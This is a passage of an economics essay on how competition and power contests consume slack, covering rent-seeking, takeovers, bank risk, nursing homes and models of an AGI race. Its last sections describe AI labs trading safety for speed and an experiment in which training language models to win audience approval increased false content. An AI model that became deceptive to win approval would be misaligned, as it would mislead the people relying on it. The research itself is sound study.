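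Nintil's main source of hope is that some people care at least a little about others. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Textbook theory predicts betrayal, but many people cooperate, and Nintil cites research in which even actual prisoners did. People who deal with each other repeatedly also have a selfish reason to cooperate. But selection can also act on kindness. In the reinvestment model, someone who gives away a fifth of their income counts as a spender and falls behind unless they get something in return.

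In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz finds that most of Alexander's fourteen traps stop short of their worst outcome. Most military budgets take a reasonable share of the economy, states that seize most of their people's wealth are rare, and people in most Malthusian traps still have lives outside work. Mowshowitz makes an exception for artificial general intelligence and other very powerful optimisers. These cases are good evidence that competition doesn't quickly destroy everything people value, but they can't rule out slow selection. After 200 years at a 5% return, the savers in the model would own only about 7% of all wealth, so hardly anyone would have noticed them.

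### Where selection bites

Competition selects strongly against slack when buyers or investors can easily compare rivals on one measure and switch to the best, and when slack doesn't improve that measure soon enough to help. This describes the market for standard masks bought by the crate much better than it describes a neighbourhood restaurant. The pressure is worse if the losers can't move to another trade, and it affects everyone if no agreement covers all the rivals. Where buyers and investors can't switch quickly, selection has to work through differences in growth, which requires either very fast growth or a very long time under the same conditions. It then makes people poorer in absolute terms only when they compete for something limited.

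Fear of future competition can eliminate some slack before that competition arrives. *Perfect Competition* compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Both players expect betrayal in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A manager who is sure that rivals will eventually cut every reserve may cut first, even if the company could have kept some slack for years.

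Investors can also remove a buffer that would have helped a firm survive. In Dutta and Radner's model, cautious firms can raise money only if investors accept a little less than the best return available. If investors insist on the best return, they fund only firms that maximise profits, all of which are certain to fail eventually.

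## How contests for power use up surplus or capture it

Leibenstein and other economists doubted the tiny estimates of the harm done by monopolies and tariffs. Robert Mundell warned in 1962 that unless someone re-examined the methods behind such figures, people would decide that "economics has ceased to be important". Leibenstein thought the estimates were too low because protected firms waste money internally. Gordon Tullock, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), gave a different reason, which was that the estimates left out what people spend to win and keep a monopoly.

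Economists had treated a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers, not a loss to society. Tullock pointed out that theft is also a transfer, since a stolen radio still works. But the thief has spent time and bought tools, and the neighbours buy locks, and none of this produces anything. Tollison (2012) makes the general point in *The economic theory of rent seeking* that transfers become social costs when people use up real resources trying to capture them.

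The economist Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974. One of her examples was India, where the government allotted some import licences in proportion to firms' production capacity. A firm could get more licences by building a bigger factory, even if it had no use for the extra space. Krueger estimated that the rents at stake in India were worth about 7% of national income, and that those from import licences in Turkey were worth about 15% of national product. These figures don't include how much people spent to win the rents, which Tullock later built a model to estimate.

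### How much of the prize the rivals spend

Suppose a government will give one firm the sole right to sell masks. The right is worth V, and n identical firms lobby for it. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending, and no firm gets its money back.

A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect to gain V·x/(x + Y) − x. It keeps adding money until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all the firms spend the same amount, then Y = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives (n − 1)V/n². Together the firms spend (n − 1)V/n, and each can expect to keep V/n². For a prize worth 100, the results are:

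| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Two firms would both be better off if they agreed to spend only $10 each, but either could then spend one more dollar and raise its chance of winning by about 2.4 percentage points, which is worth $2.40. At $25 each, an extra dollar adds slightly less than one percentage point, which is worth less than the dollar, so neither has a reason to spend more. If the mask firm's $400,000 a year came from a legal privilege, two rivals would spend a total of $200,000 a year competing for it, and ten would spend a total of $360,000.

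The share of the prize that rivals use up depends on how much luck is involved. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reviews models in which a rival's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power m, where a higher m means less luck. Two rivals competing for a prize worth V each spend m·V/4, so together they use up a quarter of the prize if m is one half and all of it if m is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a formula from real conflicts, so the numbers in the table illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

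A compromise may not reduce what rivals spend on competing. Suppose two sides agree to divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. Each still wants to improve its chances, because better chances bring a bigger share. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the two sides arm exactly as heavily as they would for an open fight, and gain only by avoiding the destruction. Similarly, two industries that settle their differences over a tariff every year will keep paying their lobbyists.

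Rivals can even spend more than the prize is worth. *Perfect Competition* gives the dollar auction as an example. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Someone who has bid 90 cents against a rival's 95 will lose the 90 cents by stopping, but can break even if a bid of a dollar wins. The rival would then rather bid $1.05 and lose 5 cents than stop and lose 95. Both can easily end up paying more than a dollar. The ride-hailing companies were in a similar position.

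An official who takes a bribe can spend it on something else, unlike the effort spent on lobbying. But a post that attracts bribes is worth having, so people compete for it and may spend years acquiring the right qualifications or friends.

Actual spending often looks far too small to use up the prize. A company that hopes to gain a billion dollars from a policy may need to spend only about ten million to get it, a puzzle that economists call the Tullock paradox. The price of favours may stay low because voters punish politicians who live too well, because politicians undercut each other, or because neither party to a corrupt deal can go to court if the other breaks it. When a prize costs 1% of its value to win, the contest uses up very little of it and the winner captures nearly all of it.

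### When one side starts ahead

A head start moves a contest from waste toward capture. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version in which one side has an advantage, such as a defender behind a wall. Let a be that side's chance of winning when both spend the same amount. The two sides still end up spending equal amounts, a(1 − a)V each, and the stronger side can expect to keep a²V. For a prize of 100:

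| Stronger side's chance | Together they spend | Stronger side keeps | Weaker side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 18 | 81 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 98 | 0.01 |

When the outcome is nearly certain, the weaker side has little reason to spend, so the stronger side needn't spend much either. Low lobbying budgets are therefore poor evidence that nobody is capturing anything, since we would expect them in a very uneven contest over a large prize as well as in an even contest over a small one.

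An earlier win is one source of such an advantage. In *Ruling the Roost*, Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024) tested this with a laboratory game in which groups of six competed for imaginary chickens. Each chicken represented a position of power and laid eggs, which the players later exchanged for money. In each round the players chose whether to run for election or to vote, and the winner got a new chicken. Chickens died after a fixed number of rounds. In one version of the game, candidates could promise that round's eggs to the voter who decided the election, and in the other they could make no promises.

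Where candidates could buy votes, winning a chicken raised a player's likelihood of winning later elections by 12.8% to 15.8%. Skilled players would tend to win more than once, so Akerlof and colleagues based this estimate on first elections and ties, where luck played a large part. On average, the top player in each group won almost half of the chickens and the bottom player won 2%. When a rule barred players from using office to gain votes, an early win slightly lowered a player's later chances, and the top player won 20% of the chickens and the bottom player 13%.

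Even with vote-buying, the winners did worse than they could have. If all players cared only about eggs and voters took the best offer each time, whoever won the first election would win every later one, unopposed and without giving away any eggs. In the laboratory, players who held at least 80% of the living chickens faced an opponent in 87.7% of elections and gave up about a third of their new eggs to stay in power. Most of them lost that position because voters chose an opponent who had promised less. The subjects were apparently willing to give up some income to bring down a dominant player.

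### The paradox of power

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gives a reason why the weaker side may gain ground even if nobody resents the strong. A poor contender loses less by neglecting ordinary production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into the fight.

Suppose one country has 120 units of resources and its neighbour has 80. Each divides them between making goods and making weapons, and the winner of a war gets all the goods that both have made. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons. Both are fighting over the same goods and give up the same amount of production for each weapon, so they want equally many. In the standard model, each puts 50 units into weapons. That leaves 100 of the original 200 units for goods, and the poorer country has an even chance of winning all the goods, although it started with only 40% of the resources.

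However, the poorer side has gained only relative to its neighbour. In peace it could have had 80 units of goods, and it can now expect 50. It comes out ahead in absolute terms only if the gap in starting resources is wide. If the two sides start with 160 and 40 units, the poorer side puts everything into weapons and can expect about 49 units of goods, compared with 40 in peace.

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects and found support for the paradox. Hirshleifer also uses the paradox to explain why governments redistribute income from the rich to the poor. The poor give up less by putting effort into politics, so they have more reason to do it.

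This result fails under several conditions. In the example above, once the richer side has more than three times as much as the poorer one, the poorer side runs out of resources before it can match its rival's weapons. The gap still narrows but no longer closes. Hirshleifer notes that the richer side pulls ahead if a small superiority in weapons is almost certain to bring victory. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that resources help a side win if people dislike risk, or if the two sides' contributions to production depend on each other.

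Two further assumptions matter more for a whole society. First, the model treats each side as a single actor, but the poorer side in politics is often many people who have each lost a few dollars and would each prefer that someone else did the fighting. Second, the model covers only one fight. When victory also brings an advantage in the next fight, winning is worth more than the immediate prize, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that people who care enough about the future may then choose war over a settlement that would make both sides richer today. A poor contender that does well in a single fight may still lose a series of them if it loses the early ones.

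### Breaking unwritten promises

A power-seeking actor can also capture surplus that other people thought was already theirs. For example, a mechanic might accept less than he is worth at 25 because everyone understands that the firm will pay him more than he is worth at 55. This suits both sides. The mechanic works hard and stays, and the firm doesn't have to supervise him closely. But the understanding isn't written into a contract, and the firm would make more money without him once he turns 55.

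Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argue that shareholders solve this problem by choosing managers who keep their word and making them hard to remove. A hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, bypasses those managers. The new owner, who never made the promises, can dismiss the older workers, press suppliers who have bought equipment that only this firm can use, and keep the proceeds. Cyert and March counted pay above what workers would accept as part of a firm's slack, and a hostile takeover can let an outsider take it.

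Small changes in pay can be worth a lot to an owner. In Shleifer and Summers's example, a firm with $100 of capital pays 14 workers $5 each, spends $20 on materials and sells its output for $100. Its profit is $10 a year, so at a 10% cost of capital it is worth $100. If it pays its workers 5% too much, its profit falls by $3.50 and its value by 35%. If its managers instead put half of all profits into projects that return 50 cents on the dollar, its value falls by 25%. A buyer can therefore gain more by cutting pay slightly than by ending these investments.

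Shleifer and Summers's main case is the financier Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. Icahn paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million over the company's earlier market value. Pilots' pay was then cut by about 30% and machinists' by 15%, and many flight attendants were replaced by new recruits at about half the pay. Shleifer and Summers estimate that this saved at least $200 million a year, but they value the savings at only $800 million in total because TWA was such a risky investment. After subtracting the shares that employees received in return, they conclude that the workers gave up at least $600 million, or one and a half times the premium.

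Some of the losses in such cases are not transferred to anyone. Youngstown Sheet and Tube, an Ohio steel company, changed hands in 1970 and again in 1979. More than 6,000 of its workers lost their jobs between 1977 and 1979. The median price of a used home in the area fell by 23% in 1981, while the national figure rose slightly. If the homes sold that year were typical, the area's housing lost more than $1 billion in value. Shleifer and Summers acknowledge that other local steel mills were also laying off workers, so the takeovers account for only part of the loss.

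Michael Jensen, the economist who did most to defend takeovers, saw them as a cure for waste. In *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), he argues that managers and shareholders clash most when a company has more cash than good projects to spend it on, because managers would rather expand than hand the money back. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* (1987), he adds that managers find it hard to abandon strategies they have spent years on, and that a newcomer with no ties to the staff or the town can do so more easily. Jensen sees this lack of ties, which worries Shleifer and Summers, as an advantage.

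Jensen also replied to them directly. The American government had deregulated the airlines in 1978, and low-cost competitors had entered the market. Jensen thought wage cuts were inevitable, with or without Icahn, because the alternative was bankruptcy. He cited a study of Michigan companies that found wages and employment were higher after an acquisition than they would otherwise have been, though he noted that most of the companies were small. Shleifer and Summers doubted that the sample contained any hostile takeovers at all.

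The economist Oliver Williamson, in a comment published with Shleifer and Summers's chapter, questioned whether there had been a promise at all. Managers in a protected industry prefer to avoid conflict, so they may agree to higher wages to placate the unions and pass the cost on to customers. On this account, TWA's workers were sharing a monopoly rent, and they lost it when competition arrived. Shleifer and Summers admit that TWA does not fit their theory well. Regulation had shaped its wages, labour relations were bad, and the old managers seem to have resisted Icahn to save their own jobs. They even suspect that the takeover made the airline more efficient.

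The TWA case is good evidence that a new owner can take a great deal from employees, but it does little to show whether they had a right to what they lost. Either way, the gain went first to the shareholders. Passengers may have benefited later if lower costs led to lower fares.

A company's share price could rise whether a buyer had ended waste or taken money from the staff, so a rise cannot settle the argument over hostile takeovers. Bhide (1988), in *The Causes and Consequences of Hostile Takeovers*, complained that critics relied on anecdotes about a few deals while defenders relied on share-price studies of friendly ones. The disagreement continued after the takeover wave ended. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, disputes some people's claim that Jensen recanted in the 2000s. Critics now make a similar charge of broken trust against private equity firms that buy nursing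 homes.

If Shleifer and Summers are right, the damage could spread to companies that nobody has taken over. Workers who expect a future owner to break the firm's promises will want their money now, and suppliers will refuse to buy specialised equipment. As evidence, Shleifer and Summers quote former Trans Union employees who said after a merger that they would never trust a large corporation again. Bengt Holmström, another commentator on the chapter, objected that these were the wrong people to ask. The theory is about workers whose firms might be taken over next, and he knew of no data on whether those workers had started to demand higher pay.

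### What people give up to be promoted

People also compete for power inside organisations, where they vie for better jobs. The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at a few large American companies in the early 1980s for his book *Moral Mazes* (1988). Many told him that above a certain level, hard work and good results had little effect on who was promoted. Having a powerful patron, belonging to the right alliance and seeming comfortable to work with mattered more. Superiors tended to take credit for their subordinates' work and pass blame down to them. Clever managers tried to move to a new post before the consequences of their old decisions appeared.

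Mowshowitz's series "Immoral Mazes", which includes *Perfect Competition*, builds a theory of selection on Jackall's book. Middle managers have invested years in a career they can't easily take elsewhere, and many of them compete for few places. Those who sacrifice their family life, friendships and scruples to get ahead have an edge over those who don't. Superiors may also prefer them, because a person with no other commitments seems more reliable. The people who reach the top and control the organisation's resources will then tend to be those who have stopped caring about much else.

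This effect grows with the size of the edge and the number of levels. Suppose one junior manager in ten will sacrifice everything for promotion, and that these managers are three times as likely as their colleagues to win each one. They will make up 25% of managers one level up, 50% two levels up and 90% four levels up. If they are only 1.2 times as likely to win each promotion, they will make up just 19% four levels up. Mowshowitz therefore treats a tall hierarchy as a warning sign.

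The theory of conflict offers some indirect support. In the model with goods and weapons, the side that is worse at making goods gives up less by fighting, so it fights more. A side that is four times as productive as the other wins only a third of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why kings and knights lived better than farmers for much of history. They suggest that something similar may happen in modern organisations that do too little to restrain office politics, because employees who are bad at their jobs have more to gain from politics than good ones do.

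In the chicken experiment, men and women won about equally often in the early rounds, but with vote-buying the women's rate of winning fell by 1.3% a round relative to the men's, and by 37.7% over the whole game. Women became dominant players less than a third as often as men did. The players did not know each other's sex, so the gap must have come from how they played. In a second experiment by Akerlof and colleagues, none of competitiveness, altruism, confidence or attitudes to risk explained the gap. The result fits the idea that repeated contests magnify small differences in behaviour, but it gives no sign that the difference here was ruthlessness.

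There is little direct evidence for the theory. Jackall studied a handful of companies four decades ago. He described how managers talked about success, but he did not count who was promoted or measure what they had given up. People who have missed a promotion may also find it comforting to believe that the winner cheated. Mowshowitz offers arguments and observations but does not compare tall hierarchies with flat ones.

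Competition between companies may also limit the damage from competition inside them. *Perfect Competition* describes a cycle in which badly run organisations decay, go bankrupt and make way for new ones. Mowshowitz worries that governments and others increasingly step in to prevent these bankruptcies, which avoids pain in the short run and protects the people in charge.

### Capture without greed or stupidity

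*Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post that its author drafted with an AI model, uses a thought experiment to try to rule out greed and foolishness as the reasons contests for power use up or capture surplus. It describes a society of artificial minds that are equally brilliant and free of malice. Each wants only to go on existing and to get better at what it does. They share a limited supply of computing power and learn from one another's different ways of thinking.

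One agent happens to get slightly ahead and uses its lead to acquire a little more computing power. Each step is sensible, but together they let that agent corner the supply. The other agents suffer at once, while the leader suffers only much later, when it has used up the resource and lost the variety of minds it was learning from. The post compares the leader to a predator that eats well until there is no prey left.

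The leader is brilliant enough to see the collapse coming, but it may carry on anyway, either because it can shift the losses onto others or because the collapse lies beyond the period it cares about. Suppose that cornering the supply earns the leader 10 a year for 20 years, then loses it 500 in a collapse, for a net loss of 300. If the leader values the future as an investor earning 10% a year would, the gains are worth 85 today and the 500 loss only 74. It would therefore go ahead, even if greater intelligence let it forecast the collapse more accurately.

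The argument that capture requires neither stupidity nor greed is persuasive about stupidity but less so about greed. An agent that knowingly lets others bear the losses from its growth may not be cruel, but it gives those losses little or no weight. If it gave them full weight, they would count against its plan from the start. The thought experiment therefore shows that capture needs neither malice nor error, as long as the agents are mainly self-interested, as Tullock assumed his lobbyists were. The post also assumes that domination ends in collapse. A leader that can maintain its own resources might never collapse, and would then have even less reason to stop.

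The post places its hope in everyone else, because they are harmed early and can't escape the harm. It also warns that capture is hard to notice. A dominant agent can control the few questions it cares about and leave the others free on the rest. It can encourage them to believe that they will soon rise too, or that somebody else is to blame for their losses. Players in the chicken game often voted against whoever had become dominant, but they knew exactly who owned the chickens because every election result was public.

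## Four cases: price wars, banks, nursing homes and AI developers

Chinese manufacturers, American banks, American nursing homes and AI developers have all lost slack or come under pressure to give it up. The cases differ in who applied the pressure and who received the proceeds. The evidence ranges from nearly two decades of patient records to models whose key numbers nobody has measured.

### Price wars in China

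The Chinese word for self-defeating competition is *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution". The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the English term in 1963 to describe rice farming in Java, where villagers put more and more labour into the same fields without producing more per person. Around 2020, Chinese students began to use *neijuan* to describe studying ever longer hours to compete for the same number of places. Officials now apply it to industries whose firms cut prices and expand output until hardly any make money.

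In May 2025, BYD, China's biggest maker of electric cars, cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34%, and other companies followed. According to the China Passenger Car Association, the car industry's profits were 7.8% of revenue in 2017, 4.3% in 2024 and about 4.1% in 2025. Solar manufacturers did worse, and many sold below cost. Reuters calculated from company filings that five of the largest shed about 87,000 workers in 2024, or 31% of their staff. In food delivery, JD.com's entry in early 2025 set off a subsidy war with Meituan and Alibaba. Meituan made an adjusted profit of 12.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2024 and an adjusted loss of 16 billion yuan a year later.

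Much of the surplus went to customers, who got cheaper cars, solar panels and lunches. Some of it came from other firms, which is a small-scale form of capture. Carmakers had been taking months to pay their suppliers, which amounts to an interest-free loan from companies that can't afford to lose the business. In June 2025, under government pressure, 17 carmakers promised to pay within 60 days.

Rivalry between firms only partly explains the fall in profits. Local governments offered land and cheap credit to attract factories and then tried to keep them open, which produces what Mowshowitz calls super-perfect competition. Weak consumer demand after the fall in property prices also hurt margins. The figures therefore show that profits shrank during the price wars, but not how much of the decline the price wars caused. Despite the industry's thin margins, BYD spent about 54 billion yuan on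 research and development in 2024, more than its net profit of 40 billion, though it may have needed much of that spending to keep up with its rivals.

The government has tried to end the price wars without ending competition. A revised law against unfair competition, in force since October 2025, bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. Officials also pressed producers of polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, to curb their output. The price of polysilicon rose from about 35,000 yuan a tonne in mid-2025 to more than 50,000 by the autumn. In January 2026, the market regulator warned the same producers not to agree on output or prices. If they all cut production, they regain their slack because customers pay higher prices, which makes such a rescue hard to distinguish from a cartel.

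### Banks with less to lose

A bank's main buffer is its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition can weaken this buffer by reducing what the owners stand to lose. When the law limits entry, a bank's owners can expect years of economic profit from its licence, which they would lose if the bank failed. The value of this expected profit, called franchise value, gives them a reason to be careful.

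Suppose a bank with insured deposits has capital of 4 and can make a bet that gains 8 half the time and loses 12 the other half, for an average loss of 2. If the bet fails, the owners lose their capital and their franchise, and the deposit insurer pays the remaining 8. With a franchise worth 10, betting costs the owners 3 on average. If competition cuts the franchise to 2, betting gains them 1 on average, although the bet still loses 2 overall.

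Keeley studied large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were relaxing their limits on where banks could expand. He treated a high stock-market value relative to book value as a sign of market power. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, so investors apparently thought they were safer. Competition gave some of the banks' former profits to borrowers and depositors through better interest rates, and it shifted some of the risk to the deposit insurer. However, good management could also explain why a bank had both a high market value and plenty of capital.

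Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argue that market power can instead make banks riskier. A bank with few rivals charges higher interest on its loans, which gives borrowers a reason to take bigger risks.

Studies of American bank deregulation have produced conflicting results on whether competition makes banks riskier. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, found that removing barriers to interstate banking made banks riskier. Goetz (2018), in *Competition and Bank Stability*, found that removing barriers to entry made banks more stable by improving their profitability and the quality of their loans.

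An older American law allows a cleaner comparison. In the late nineteenth century, the founders of a national bank needed $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) used this threshold to compare similar towns. Where entry was cheaper, banks lent more and business activity increased, but the banks also took more risks and failed more often. National banks had no deposit insurance then, so competition can apparently make banks less cautious even without it. This is good evidence for the direction of Keeley's effect, though it comes from small-town banks without modern capital rules.

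### Nursing homes under new owners

Slack in a nursing home is mostly staff time. A nursing assistant with a few spare minutes can notice that a patient is confused or help her walk to the window. Private equity firms, which buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and usually sell them within several years, have bought many American nursing homes.

Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues (2021), in *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, examined about 18,000 nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms had bought nearly 1,700. To measure changes in staffing, they compared each home before and after its sale, using homes that had not been sold as a control group. Deaths were harder to compare, because the new owners tended to attract healthier patients, so simple comparisons hid the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance between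 patients and homes, since patients usually choose a home nearby and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm is partly a matter of luck.

They found that going to a private-equity home raised the death rate of short-stay patients on Medicare by about 10%, counting deaths up to 90 days after discharge. That implies about 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. In the version published in 2024, the increase is 11%. Frontline nursing assistants' hours per patient fell by about 3%, and patients were about 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs.

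Medicare's spending per patient rose by 11% despite the savings on staff, and the homes' costs shifted toward interest, rent and the monitoring fees that private equity firms charge the companies they own. A new owner often sells a home's building and has the home rent it back. This is close to what Shleifer and Summers feared from hostile takeovers, since the people who lost out had little way to enforce what they had been counting on.

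The study is the strongest evidence in the four cases, because it follows individual patients and addresses the main objection to a simple comparison. Its findings apply most directly to patients whose choice of home depends on distance, and less to long-term residents. It is also better evidence of capture than of competition's damage. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* that private equity owners tended to raise staffing in homes with many local rivals and cut it in homes with few. When families can compare homes on staffing, slack is part of what a home sells.

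### Managers left in peace

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best monopoly profit is a quiet life. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested this idea using laws that many American states passed in the 1980s to make hostile takeovers harder. Because states passed these laws at different times, the paper could compare factories whose parent company had just gained protection with similar factories whose parent company had not.

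Protected managers paid their workers more, especially white-collar staff. They closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. These managers seem to have wanted mainly to avoid trouble rather than build empires, which is what Jensen expected of managers with money to spare. Part of the shareholders' loss went to employees as pay, so not all of it was waste, though the drop in productivity is harder to defend.

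Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, object that companies had other legal defences, so the anti-takeover laws are a poor measure of when managers became safe from takeovers. Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that performance fell after these laws only in industries with little competition. If Giroud and Mueller are right, rivals can discipline managers whom shareholders can't easily remove.

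Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*. They interviewed managers at 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and scored 18 practices, such as how the firm tracked its output and dealt with poor performance. Badly run firms were more common where competition was weak and where a founding family had handed control to its eldest son. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the long tail of badly managed firms.

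A later study of English public hospitals, by Bloom, Van Reenen and two colleagues, found that having one more rival nearby improved a hospital's management and the survival of its heart-attack patients. The government fixes these hospitals' prices, so they could not compete by cutting staff and charging less. Competition on quality may protect useful slack and may also make managers give up some comfort.

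### Models of the AI race

In AI development, slack is the time, money and computing power that a company can spend on making its systems safe instead of making them more powerful. Outsiders know little about how companies divide these resources, so economists have mostly studied the tradeoff with theoretical models.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that equal or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. Being first is worth an enormous amount, and a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

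In this model, when more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, the firms still race to build AGI even though doing so has a negative expected value.

As a simplified example of how that can happen, suppose a firm values winning safely at 100 and a catastrophe at −300. It gets nothing if a rival wins safely or if nobody builds AGI.

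| Chance that AGI causes a catastrophe | Firm's average result if it is first | If a rival is first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +20 | −60 |
| 25% | 0 | −75 |
| 30% | −20 | −90 |

At 30%, the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if somebody is going to build it, the firm does better by being first. The risk of catastrophe is the same in both columns, so it doesn't affect the firm's choice between them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that the risk also cancels out in its 2025 model of an AGI race. If the firm thinks its rivals are more careless than it is, it has even more reason to race.

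Bueno de Mesquita thinks company leaders who ask for regulation while spending billions on the race could mean what they say, even if they are acting out of self-interest. He told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean, that their firms may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Extra resources bring AGI sooner however many firms are competing, but their effect on risk depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. Below it, a richer firm may put enough of the extra money into safety to reduce the risk. Above it, firms spend the money on racing each other, so a developer can have billions of dollars and still have no slack.

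Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), where two rivals are the worst case and adding more usually reduces recklessness. Each developer in the model chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers. The risk depends only on the least cautious developer, so one that is stricter than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer. All of them therefore end up with the same restrictions, at a level that depends on the developer that most wants to win.

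A developer at that common level may still be tempted to loosen its restrictions further to improve its odds of winning. A small advantage improves those odds less when there are many rivals. The temptation is proportional to (n − 1)/n², as each firm's spending was in the lobbying example. Each developer's expected prize also shrinks as rivals join, so developers are less afraid of losing it in a catastrophe, but this matters little if a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race.

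The models differ on how an extra developer affects danger. In Polborn's earlier model, an extra developer adds no danger unless it is more reckless than everyone else. In the later one, it takes a share of a fixed pool of resources and spends more of that share on speed. The later model seems more realistic if safety mainly requires researchers and computing power, and the earlier one if safety mainly requires holding back.

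*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The modeled period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period. A common limit on research, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The difference arises from two incentives: each lab wants the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. Averaged over both orders of removing the two incentives, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap.

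These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The fast race is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a result. Waiting is also very valuable in the model because a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If safety research achieves much less than that, the extra 51 months will prevent fewer disasters.

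### When danger restrains the rivals

A shared danger can also lead competitors to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In their model of two firms, a firm that faces a low risk keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops.

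Whether that happens depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If each can see this at once, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If the news travels too slowly, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain in the model. If it travels somewhat faster, another problem arises because each firm would like to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

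In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and by 10% if they develop only as fast as safety research allows. Racing then adds 10 percentage points to their annual growth, so they do better by slowing down together if racing carries a hazard of catastrophe above 10% a year.

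That does not guarantee that developers will slow down. At intermediate levels of danger, a firm's best choice can be to match its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. Racing stops being a stable outcome only when the danger is high. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Developers may keep more slack for safety if they believe the danger is serious and can see what their rivals are doing. However, the model has only two firms, and they agree on how great the danger is.

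### An experiment with competing messages

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training language models to win over an audience affects their honesty. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product advertisements, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, biographies and news reports. The model wrote two versions of each text, and another AI model, playing 20 different people, commented on both and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, which the table shows, they also trained it to predict the comments.

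The researchers compared the trained models with their untrained versions on new items, using GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. Human evaluators checked how accurately GPT-4o identified it.

| Task and model | Trained version wins | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
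| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

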